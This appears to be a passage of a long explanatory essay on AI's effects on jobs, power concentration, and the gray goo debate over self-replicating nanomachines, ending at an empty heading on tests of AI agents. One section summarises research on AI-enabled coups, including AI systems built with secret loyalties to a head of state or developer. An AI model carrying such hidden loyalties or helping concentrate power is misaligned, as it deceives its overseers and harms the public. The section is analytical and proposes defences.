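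*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which people still have work after AI can replace some of them. Once AI becomes productive enough, the workers it can replace leave ordinary production and take jobs building AI, which requires their labor. AI complements the work of the others. If AI systems could build their own successors, the jobs building AI would disappear too.

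Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, much like the ceiling on the clerk's wage. Labor's share of total income approaches zero, but workers' incomes need not be small if the economy is huge. The clerk's wage was comfortable while machine time was expensive, so wages depend heavily on whether computing power stays scarce.

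### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of trouble in the American data is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorted occupations by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could do their tasks, and found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose about 6 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

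Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Departures, including layoffs, did not rise. Base pay did not adjust to match, so there is no sign here of the wage ceiling in the clerk example. This may be only weak evidence against such a ceiling, because a company that finds a machine cheaper than a recruit will probably leave the job unfilled before it offers someone a tenth of the usual salary.

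The losses also differ from those Kaczynski predicted. They are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and among young workers whose jobs rely on knowledge that schools and textbooks can teach. Experienced workers in jobs that rely more on practice have done better. Kaczynski expected employers to demand more training, but training would help less if a machine could learn the same material from books.

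Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Something else may have hurt graduates' job prospects, or AI may have hurt them because graduates tend to do exposed work. Some of the gap also predates ChatGPT.

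Two European studies found declines in hiring or employment among young people in occupations highly exposed to AI. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, against 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to a study that Bertheau wrote with four other economists and discusses in *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir* (2026). In Germany, the ifo Institute counted about 239,000 full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations, down from 279,000 in 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The German researchers warned that demographic change and longer education could explain part of the fall.

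Other findings point the opposite way. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no unusual rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. In Canada, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs more vulnerable to replacement, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Infobae reports that Eurofound, an EU agency, found that the share of newly hired young Europeans entering occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7 percent in 2019 to 30.3 percent in 2025.

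Some companies that spend heavily on AI are hiring more young people. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. But growing firms have more money for both software and staff, so the result doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

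These studies partly disagree because they count different things. If a graduate who wants to be a programmer works in a shop instead, employment is lower in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment is no higher. AI may well be making some office jobs harder to enter, but the data do not establish how much of the decline it has caused. They also cannot establish what would happen in the scenario in paragraph 174, where machines do everything better than people.

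### Whether those in control would provide for the rest

In paragraph 163, Kaczynski had already given a reason to think the elite's character would matter less than paragraph 174 implies. He predicted that even the few people with real power would have very little freedom, just as politicians and executives keep their positions only while they stay within narrow limits. He developed this idea into a theory in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), which he wrote in prison.

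Kaczynski's theory concerns "self-propagating systems," which tend to promote their own survival and either grow or give rise to similar systems. Organisms, companies, states and political movements are all examples. He argued that such systems compete, and that natural selection favors those that seek short-term power with little regard for the long term. He imagined rival kingdoms in a forest. Those that clear the most land can feed more people and raise larger armies, so they conquer the kingdoms that spare their trees, even if deforestation later ruins them all. Modern transport and communication allow a few systems to compete worldwide, and he expected that competition to destroy the conditions for complex life. Such systems would look after people only while doing so gave them an advantage. A kind elite would therefore lose power to an unkind one, or become unkind to keep it.

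Kaczynski's theory explains why generosity can be a disadvantage in a contest for power, but he greatly overstated how reliably the contest eliminates it. Natural selection usually needs many competitors, with losers disappearing and winners passing on their traits. Selection among a handful of global powers is therefore weak, and a state can survive for centuries despite wasteful policies. Competitors can also restrain one another, as governments did when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many rich countries have paid pensions for generations without losing out to countries that let their old people starve.

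Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They start from the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens because the government gets its money from oil. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI did the work instead, governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people, and people would have less bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up, starting with entry-level jobs. The American payroll data fit that first stage but provide little evidence about the later stages, in which AI replaces managers as well.

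Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse because it became rich from oil and still provides well for its citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people never stopped working and paying taxes. Drago and Laine conclude from such cases that countries should strengthen democratic institutions before AI removes people's economic leverage. They also favor technology that prevents AI disasters without concentrating power, and widely available AI that makes people more productive. None of this guarantees that people's work will stay valuable, but voters could still claim a share of the wealth if it doesn't.

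Those votes would matter little if a small group could ignore them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this check. A head of state might replace reluctant staff with systems loyal only to him, or a developer might build secret loyalties into systems that a government later used. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI with superior abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking. Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment could reduce people's influence bit by bit without anyone plotting against them.

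In paragraph 174, Kaczynski took for granted that control would pass to a tiny elite. Davidson and colleagues explain how this could happen and suggest ways to prevent it. They propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful AI capabilities. A would-be dictator would still need systems capable of replacing most of the people who might disobey, and rivals with similar systems could resist. The danger would be greatest if one company or government gained a large lead and its leaders could dismiss the people responsible for the checks.

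## How fast a self-replicating machine could spread

Dependence and displacement would both take years, because people have to build each machine, pay for it and put it to work. Runaway replication could happen faster because the machines would make their own copies. Joy called self-replication the "dangerous amplifying factor" that his three technologies share. A bomb's damage is limited by the amount of explosive put into it, while a replicator's damage depends on how much material it finds to make copies from. Whoever releases a replicator pays for only the first one and can't recall the copies.

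Self-replication was so central to the warning that Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, his rebuttal that October, described Joy's whole mission as an alarm about self-replicating technologies. But the contrast Joy drew with older weapons is less sharp than he suggested. Smallpox replicates, and governments were making weapons out of germs long before anyone talked about nanotechnology. Even a nuclear explosion involves exponential growth, though the blast scatters the fuel and ends the growth almost at once. Joy's three technologies also differ enormously in how fast they could replicate. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, whereas a robot would need something like mines, smelters and chip factories to make another robot. So the fear of sudden runaway growth applies mostly to microscopic replicators, and how much harm they could do depends on what stops them.

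### Drexler's bottle of chemicals

The standard illustration comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints. Drexler imagined a replicator of a billion atoms floating in a bottle of chemicals. It places a million atoms per second, so it builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. The copies also build copies, so the number of replicators doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, it has doubled 36 times and reached 2^36, or 68.7 billion, which matches Drexler's "over 68 billion." If only the original built copies, it would make 36 in that time.

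He added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, which also checks out. If the average atom in the machine is about as heavy as a carbon atom, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10^-17 kg, and the 68.7 billion that exist after ten hours together weigh 1.4 milligrams. They reach a ton after about 66 doublings, or 18 hours.

The bottle would have to contain more than a ton of chemicals, and the replicators would need energy. By the same arithmetic, an ordinary bacterium that weighs a trillionth of a gram and divides every 20 minutes would have descendants outweighing the Earth in under two days. This never happens, because bacteria run out of food, get eaten or poison themselves with their own waste.

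Drexler feared that artificial replicators might escape these limits. He described tough, omnivorous "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. This became known as the gray goo problem, although the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that replicators could wipe out life and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Drexler later dismissed the scenario as "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, though he still thought advanced nanotechnologies raised serious concerns.

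### Freitas's ideal case

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first to quantify what might limit gray goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is dated April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, and cites the essay as its first reference. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating the whole living environment. He concentrated on replicators that consume living matter because it would give them both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock contains little of either.

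He began by ignoring every obstacle. The mass of the replicators then grows as

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M(t) is the replicators' total mass after t seconds, M₀ is their starting mass, τ (tau) is the time a replicator takes to copy itself, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The mass grows by a factor of e in each replication time because Freitas assumed that every part of a new copy starts working as soon as it is in place. If copies start working only when complete, the mass doubles in each replication time instead.

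Turning the formula around gives the time needed to reach any given mass:

t = τ × ln(M(t) ÷ M₀)

Freitas started with a single replicator of 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, about as heavy as the smallest cells that can live on their own, and stopped at 1.2 × 10^15 kg, roughly the mass of carbon in all living things. The final mass is 7 × 10^32 times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so the growth takes 76 replication times, or 109 doublings. If the replication time τ is 100 seconds, which Freitas considered a reasonable minimum, this takes about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. If each copy starts replicating only once it is complete, the 109 doublings take three hours.

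With Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, the machines would consume the entire living world in 21 hours in the ideal case. Freitas also tried a replication time of one second, which shortens this to 76 seconds, but he thought such a machine was probably unachievable because it would produce far more heat and make more errors.

The time needed hardly depends on how much life there is. If Freitas overestimated that amount tenfold, the process would be less than four minutes shorter. Most of the growth in mass also comes near the end. The replicators spend 41 of the 76 replication times reaching a combined weight of one kilogram, and they pass 1 percent of their final mass less than eight minutes before the end. If growth followed this pattern, anyone who waited to see large-scale damage before responding would be too late.

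### Distance and scarce elements

The formula assumes that every replicator always has food within reach. But replicators spreading from one point soon use up the food in the middle. Then only those near the edge can multiply, and no faster than they can reach new food. Freitas assumed a speed of 10 meters per second, about the average wind speed. His table gives about 30 days for replicators released at one point to cover the Earth, although traveling 20,000 kilometers directly to the far side at that speed would take only 23 days.

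He estimated that 10,000 evenly spread starting points would shorten this to six hours. Distance therefore protects well against an accident in one place but poorly against someone who has prepared a worldwide release.

Replicators also need every chemical element they are made of, and the scarcest one can limit how fast they multiply, as iron limits plankton growth in parts of the ocean. In the designs Freitas checked, sulfur was the most limiting element. It makes up as much as 8 percent of their weight but only 0.2 percent of a human body, so collecting enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower. The two-hour case would then take about three and a half days. This limit is not firm, because it comes from a few early designs, and Freitas thought designers could get around most shortages of other elements. Oxygen would not run short, since burning an amount of sugar equal to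 all living matter would use only about 0.5 percent of the oxygen in the air.

### The heat limit

Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Building things molecule by molecule releases waste heat, and Freitas used Drexler's estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product, five times what a kilogram of wood releases when it burns. At that rate, one kilogram of replicators copying themselves every 100 seconds would give off a megawatt of heat, as much as several hundred electric kettles.

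The Earth gets rid of extra heat by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Freitas calculated how much extra heat goes with a given temperature:

P = (2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴) − (1.75 × 10^17)

P is the heat from the replicators in watts, T is the average surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and the last number is the heat from sunlight. Without replicators, P is zero and T is 281, or 8°C. The real average is several degrees higher because of greenhouse gases, which the formula leaves out. At 285, which is 4°C warmer, P is about 10^16 watts, roughly a thousand times the power people were generating in 2000.

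Freitas then considered the last doubling, when the replicators convert the remaining half of the living world. His figures imply that this would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. At 10^16 watts, the release would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. Any faster release would warm the Earth by more than 4°C.

His estimates for the last doubling depend heavily on how much heat each kilogram of product releases:

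| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

At 100°C water boils, and the replicators' living food cooks.

The heat limit would not slow growth at first. Replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds would reach the 4°C limit when they weighed about ten million tons, after less than two hours of ideal growth. From then on, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before, so the last doubling would take about as long as all the earlier ones combined. Freitas gives 20 months for the whole process in his abstract, but by his method the last doubling alone takes 20 months and the whole heat-limited stage takes about 40.

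Correcting a different problem with Freitas's figures shortens the time by much more. Drexler's 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished product. Freitas's total applies it to every kilogram of living matter on Earth, although less than a quarter of that matter could become replicators, and only half of those would appear in the last doubling. By his own estimate, burning all living matter would release about 10^23 joules, so the replicators couldn't get five times that much from eating half of it. If the 100 MJ applies only to the finished product, the last doubling takes about ten weeks, and the whole heat-limited stage takes between four and five months. That is still far longer than two hours, but much shorter than the figure people quoted from the paper.

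Freitas also considered whether the heat might go unnoticed. If it spread evenly through the oceans and land, it would warm them by only about a hundredth of a degree. But he argued that most of it would stay close to the replicators, which would be on the plants they were eating, under a layer of still air that conducts heat poorly. People would then notice patches of hot ground, and probably dying forests, well before they measured any change in the world's climate.

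### Early detection

Freitas concluded from this that gray goo faces a trade-off between speed and concealment. Fast replicators would produce enough heat to be detected, while replicators slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would need many years. He estimated that the slow ones would also have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year just to outpace regrowth.

He extended the argument to replicators that might multiply elsewhere before attacking living things. He calculated that the heat from replicators on the seabed would be noticeable before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon. Replicators on bare rock would depend on sunlight, and even if they covered all the land, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

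His case for early detection is weakest for replicators that float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. He calculated that they could go from blocking 1 percent of the sunlight, which instruments could already detect in 2000, to darkening the whole sky in about three and a half hours. A single pass of his proposed cleanup would take 24 hours, even with equipment already in place around the world. Defenders could still catch up, because once the sky was dark the replicators would shade one another and stop growing exponentially. He estimated that they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon. More sensitive dust monitors might detect them earlier, and the best he thought possible would give about 14 hours of warning before the sky went dark. Still, a warning of three and a half hours is hard to reconcile with his statement that all the scenarios allow early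 detection and a rapid, effective defense.

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that can forage on their own, with exceptions for biological organisms and computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research program on countermeasures. He didn't expect gray goo to arise by chance, because a machine that could eat every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to build. A moratorium is therefore more useful than it would be if gray goo could easily arise by accident, but it would only stop people who obey it.

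### The argument on the Extropians list

In May 2000, Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of Freitas's paper and prepared its web version, shared it with the Extropians mailing list. The list was a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, many of whom followed nanotechnology closely. The programmer Hal Finney replied on May 13 in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000). He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but disagreed with nearly all the conclusions Freitas had drawn from them.

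Finney thought the 20-month scenario made no sense, because gray goo would have to be trying to take over the world without anyone noticing. He imagined people losing New York and dismissing the idea of gray goo because the global temperature had not risen by more than four degrees. He found a hotter scenario from Freitas more plausible, in which the Earth warms to 27°C and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. But if the replicators released 10 MJ of heat per kilogram instead of 100, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. If the heat figure applies only to the finished product, they would shrink to about three days.

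Finney had a good reason to question the 100 MJ figure. Drexler's estimate was for systems in which saving energy was not a main goal, whereas an attacker trying to avoid detection would want to save it. Finney also pointed out that plants need only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, according to Freitas, and asked why nanotechnology should do worse than biology. This comparison looks mistaken, because 38 MJ is roughly the energy a plant stores for each kilogram of carbon, not the heat it wastes. Glucose holds about 16 MJ per kilogram and is 40 percent carbon. Finney also overstated the speed when he wrote that replicators as efficient as theory allows could finish in as little as 76 seconds. That number comes from the calculation that leaves out heat, and even at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the last doubling alone takes 17 minutes at the boiling point of water.

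Finney's objection to the defense doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Freitas's most ambitious plan calls for about 10^21 microscopic monitors, enough to inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney considered this one of the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attacker in the calculation is an early machine that he thought less efficient than a green plant. By the time anyone had built such a defense, he wrote, gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over." Freitas also said much more about detecting an attack than about stopping one.

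Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed that the 20-month scenario was unrealistic and said Freitas's paper was meant to set limits. He thought the amount of warning mattered less than Finney supposed. If people had stockpiled defenses, they could deploy them within days or weeks, and if they had ignored the threat, even 20 months wouldn't save them. He also argued that machines must work slowly to waste very little energy, and said he knew of no evidence that they could be both efficient and fast. This is a strong reply to the figure of 0.1 MJ per kilogram, which requires nearly every step to be reversible. It is weaker against Finney's 10 MJ, a hundred times higher, because Bradbury didn't say how slow such a machine would have to be.

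Bradbury also disputed the mismatch between attacker and defender. He argued that the defense could start with existing instruments that measure heat and gases in the air, and grow more sophisticated along with the threat. Replicators that grew faster than plants would change the heat, gases and light coming from the land they were consuming, and he challenged Finney to explain how they could hide that from defenders with equally good technology. He thought defenders would also have an advantage because destroying a nanoscale machine takes far less energy than building one. But he admitted that the paper conflated early and mature nanotechnology and had perhaps not stated clearly enough its assumption that the two sides were about equally advanced, which would not hold if the attackers developed the technology first.

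Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), who had also commented on drafts and later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, sided with Finney in another message titled *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He expected nanotechnology to produce better fighter jets and large numbers of nuclear weapons well before it could produce gray goo, so even a perfect defense against goo would not make nanotechnology safe. He also thought the attackers in Freitas's analysis were too passive. If defenders' machines could detect replicators, the replicators might also detect those machines and hide. He compared the analysis to proving that a computer rejects wrong passwords and then declaring the Internet secure.

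Yudkowsky's most useful criticism was of Freitas's assumption that a single radiation hit would disable an airborne replicator. Engineers are right to assume that a machine breaks easily when they want to prove it will work, but estimating the fastest possible spread requires assuming that replicators are robust. Yudkowsky suggested redoing the calculation with machines that survive a thousand hits or more. He also opposed calling for an international moratorium so early, because the publicity might lead to a ban on all nanotechnology.

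### Which conclusions hold up

The same criticism applies to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. It may be a sensible guess for early machines, but a limit on speed has to use the lowest figure an attacker could achieve. Freitas's 20 months is therefore an estimate for one kind of machine, and it is wrong even on his own assumptions.

His central physical point, that replicators have to travel and get rid of heat, still holds. No machine could therefore convert the living world in the 76 seconds, or probably even the two hours, that the growth formula alone gives. Drexler's "matter of days" remains possible only if the machine is efficient and its makers release it in many places at once. The trade-off between speed and concealment also holds, at least for comparable machines. Bradbury and Finney agreed that people would notice large-scale destruction, and a hot spot of a megawatt per kilogram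 would be hard to miss.

Freitas didn't show that people could stop gray goo once they had noticed it. Four years later, Freitas and Merkle wrote that effective countermeasures "should be feasible" but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. This is more cautious than the paper's description of defenses that people could readily conceive, and closer to what the calculation supports. Freitas and Merkle report that Joy responded to the paper in late 2000 by calling a protective shield of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

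## Whether self-replicating machines can be built, and the rules proposed for them

Freitas and his critics calculated how fast gray goo could spread but didn't settle whether anyone could build it. Joy based his forecast of a breakthrough in assemblers within twenty years on the progress of molecular electronics. Manifest Technology quotes him as expecting that progress to keep computers improving for another 30 years at the rate of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

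The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) lists some of the benefits Joy expected from assemblers, including very cheap solar power and cures for cancer and the common cold. The article recommends his essay but doubts his forecast. Chemists had already made peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could copy themselves, but the article considers this still very far from a self-replicating machine.

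### What became of the forecast

Joy's twenty years ended in 2020, and nobody has yet publicly demonstrated an assembler. Molecular electronics had fallen short of expectations earlier. The journal *Science* named molecular circuits its breakthrough of the year for 2001, but in 2002 an inquiry found that Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, who had reported some of the most striking results, had fabricated data. Other researchers had genuine results but could not reliably wire up as many molecules as a processor needs. Chip makers meanwhile kept shrinking silicon transistors, so they had little reason to switch to molecular circuits.

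Nanotechnology attracted the money Joy expected, though from other sources, and little of it went toward assemblers. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* reported in early 2007 that the United States government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology. Most research concerned tiny particles and new materials, some of them already used in cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers, so investors could make money from nanotechnology without developing assemblers. Molecular manufacturing had received no federal research money, and only a tiny group of people worked on it, using technical analysis and computer models.

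Chemists have since built molecules with moving parts. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and making such machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described one that comes closer to Drexler's idea. A ring moves along a molecular track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a peptide. It takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome, which makes proteins in cells, can add 15 or more every second. Leigh's machine is a real advance in controlling chemistry, but it can use its track only once and is far from an assembler that could build a copy of itself.

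### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's answer

In September 2001, Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckyball, argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible.

He first explained why anyone would want assemblers to replicate. A few grams of product might need 6 × 10^23 chemical bonds. If a single assembler made a billion bonds a second, it would take 6 × 10^14 seconds, or about 19 million years, to finish. A manufacturer would therefore need a vast number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them is to have them build each other.

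Smalley then raised two objections to the assembler itself:

- Fat fingers. A chemical reaction depends on several atoms around the place where the bond forms, as well as the one being added. Smalley thought an assembler would have to control all of them, with a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators also consist of atoms, so they would be too large to fit into a space about a nanometer across.
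- Sticky fingers. An atom that a manipulator picks up may bond to the manipulator, which then cannot release it in the right place.

Drexler and several colleagues replied the same year that nobody had proposed an assembler with such fingers. Their design would hold a reactive molecule on the end of a tool and press it against a chosen spot on the product. Bonds within the tool and the product would hold the surrounding atoms in place. To release the molecule, the tool would have to bind it more weakly than the product does. Drexler pointed to ribosomes and enzymes as proof that molecular machines can position and join molecules without a finger for every atom.

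Drexler and Smalley continued their argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked what liquid it would work in. Enzymes as we know them need water, and he argued that a water-based system could not make the steel, silicon and other materials that Drexler's machines would require. Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes or solvents, and that small mechanical devices would carry reactive molecules into position. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not ensure the intended reaction, and he accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

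Smalley's first objection was too broad. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom. They needed one tip rather than several manipulators, and the molecule did not stay stuck to it. But they worked in a vacuum at about 13 degrees above absolute zero, with a microscope far larger than the product. Drexler's comparison to ribosomes is similarly limited, because the fact that cells can build proteins is little evidence that a stiff machine can be built without water.

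They also left open whether a machine could perform a long series of such reactions with few enough mistakes. Suppose each placement goes wrong with probability p and the copy requires n placements. The chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np)

Drexler's imaginary replicator contains a billion atoms. If it places them one at a time and makes one mistake in a million, each copy has about 1,000 errors. Even at one mistake in a billion, only about 37 percent of the copies are perfect. Designers could make a few errors harmless by adding spare parts and checks, much as cells proofread their DNA, but they would then have to build the checking machinery too.

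When Smalley died in 2005, no experiment had settled the dispute. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the subject late in 2006. According to The New Atlantis, it found that the work consisted mainly of "abstract models" and called for experiments leading to demonstrations. This was a fairer verdict than either man's, since Smalley had not shown that every design must fail and Drexler had no working design.

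### Manufacturing without replicators in the wild

Smalley's figure of 19 million years shows why manufacturers would want enormous numbers of tiny machines, but it doesn't mean the machines must be able to survive and multiply outdoors. One way to prevent this is the broadcast architecture, which Freitas described in 2000 as a well-known and inherently safe alternative. The assemblers carry no complete plan for building anything. An outside computer sends each instruction to all of them at once, for example as pulses of pressure in the liquid around them, and they all make the same movement. They stop working if an operator turns off the signal or they drift out of range. They can also be smaller because they don't need to store the plan.

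Designers could combine this with other restrictions. Freitas and Merkle mention limits on a machine's control over itself, what it consumes, its movement and its ability to change. For example, a machine might depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or be fixed to a surface. Any one of these restrictions might fail, but a machine that got loose would have to overcome all of them. Bacteria have none of these restrictions, so comparing such a machine to a germ would be misleading.

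In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler went further and argued that people don't need small self-replicating machines at all. A nanofactory could instead contain rows of fixed devices that each perform a simple step and pass their parts on, as machines do in an ordinary factory. The whole factory could still make another factory, so output could double repeatedly, but each doubling would need a human order and more of the special materials. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes their judgment that self-replicating machines on the loose would be "undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary."

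According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had co-founded, a gray goo replicator in the wild would need five things in one tiny package: a way to move, a protective shell, a full set of plans with a computer to read them, a way to digest random chemicals, and a way to build. The devices in a nanofactory can only build, and they stop working if removed from the factory.

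The center concluded that developing molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of producing gray goo by accident. This answers one version of Joy's worry. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (Walker, 2000), he said he feared a villain from a James Bond film less than a normal business venture with a disastrous and unforeseen result. A business that made ordinary products in a nanofactory would have no reason to add the other four abilities. But "absolutely" is too strong for a technology nobody has built, especially if a company deliberately gave machines some of those abilities so they could clean up pollution or work inside the body.

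The proposed rules would not stop a person who wants to build a replicator. The center thought gray goo had almost no military or commercial value and limited value to terrorists, although someone might use it for blackmail. It was more worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because people already released computer viruses for the challenge. Phoenix and Drexler expected weapons to be a greater danger than gray goo, because weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment.

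### The rules people proposed

The Foresight Institute had started work on safety rules before Joy's essay appeared. It held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and version 3.7 of its draft guidelines is dated June 4, 2000. According to Freitas and Merkle, the fear that replicators could make the Earth largely uninhabitable motivated the drafting.

The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage designs that could evolve. They recommend that a replicator carrying its own plans should encrypt them, so that a copying error scrambles the plans instead of producing a slightly different machine. This is clever because natural selection needs variants that still work. The guidelines also suggest dependence on artificial fuel or broadcast instructions, expiration dates, and records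 that would let investigators trace copies to their source. But the guidelines were voluntary, so they would be unlikely to stop a hobbyist who wanted to release a replicator.

Freitas later expanded his proposed moratorium into a system that would ban the most dangerous machines and regulate safer ones according to their risk. He compared this to the treatment of explosives, where almost anyone may buy a highway flare, licensed professionals may use stronger materials, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons. The comparison is useful for deciding what factories may own, but it may overstate how well a ban would work, because a single working illegal replicator could copy itself, while a few illegal fireworks do only limited damage. Freitas did not expect everyone to obey, which is why he had earlier called for monitoring and defenses.

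Public debate about regulation soon turned to products that companies were already selling. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization, discussed gray goo in its 2003 report *The Big Down*, but considered machines made from living material a nearer danger. Its call for a moratorium, however, concerned synthetic nanoparticles in laboratories and new commercial products. Companies were using these particles before anyone knew much about their effects on health. According to The New Atlantis, a research center at Rice, Smalley's university, looked in 2002 for earlier toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials and found none, although the field was producing more than 12,000 citations a year.

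The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report for the British government in July 2004. They discussed gray goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. Their main recommendations concerned nanoparticles. They wanted regulators to check whether existing rules protected people and the environment, and a scientific committee to assess nanoparticles before companies used them in products. Late in 2006 they said they were seriously concerned about the lack of progress in understanding these materials. They did not call for a moratorium, as the ETC Group had, but both thought nanoparticles deserved attention first.

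In late 2006, Berkeley, California, passed the first local nanomaterials regulation in the United States, an ordinance requiring companies to disclose their work with such materials. Federal regulators had meanwhile decided they could treat a Samsung washing machine as a pesticide because the company advertised that its silver ions killed bacteria. Samsung could have avoided the rule by dropping the claim, without changing the machine. Both rules dealt with particles that could not copy themselves and would have done almost nothing about gray goo.

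### Replication on computer networks

Nobody has made an assembler that copies itself, but a program can already do so because copying a file is easy and nearly perfect. It is harder for the program to get onto another computer and stay there. Joy considered self-replicating programs a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a service. The Register called the threat from viruses minimal for most users and noted that antivirus companies profited from scares.

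Joy's description of the direct effect of self-replicating software has proved fairly accurate, but whether that effect is only a nuisance depends on what the disabled computer was doing. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers around the world, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The worm spread only through the network, but patients depended on the machines it reached. Self-replicating software can therefore do much more harm in a society that has also drifted into dependence on machines, although Joy treated the two dangers separately.

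Ordinary computer worms can also spread far faster than Drexler's replicators. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long, initially doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. However, it used a single flaw and could not find others, so computers whose administrators had fixed that flaw were safe from infection.

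### Tests of AI agents

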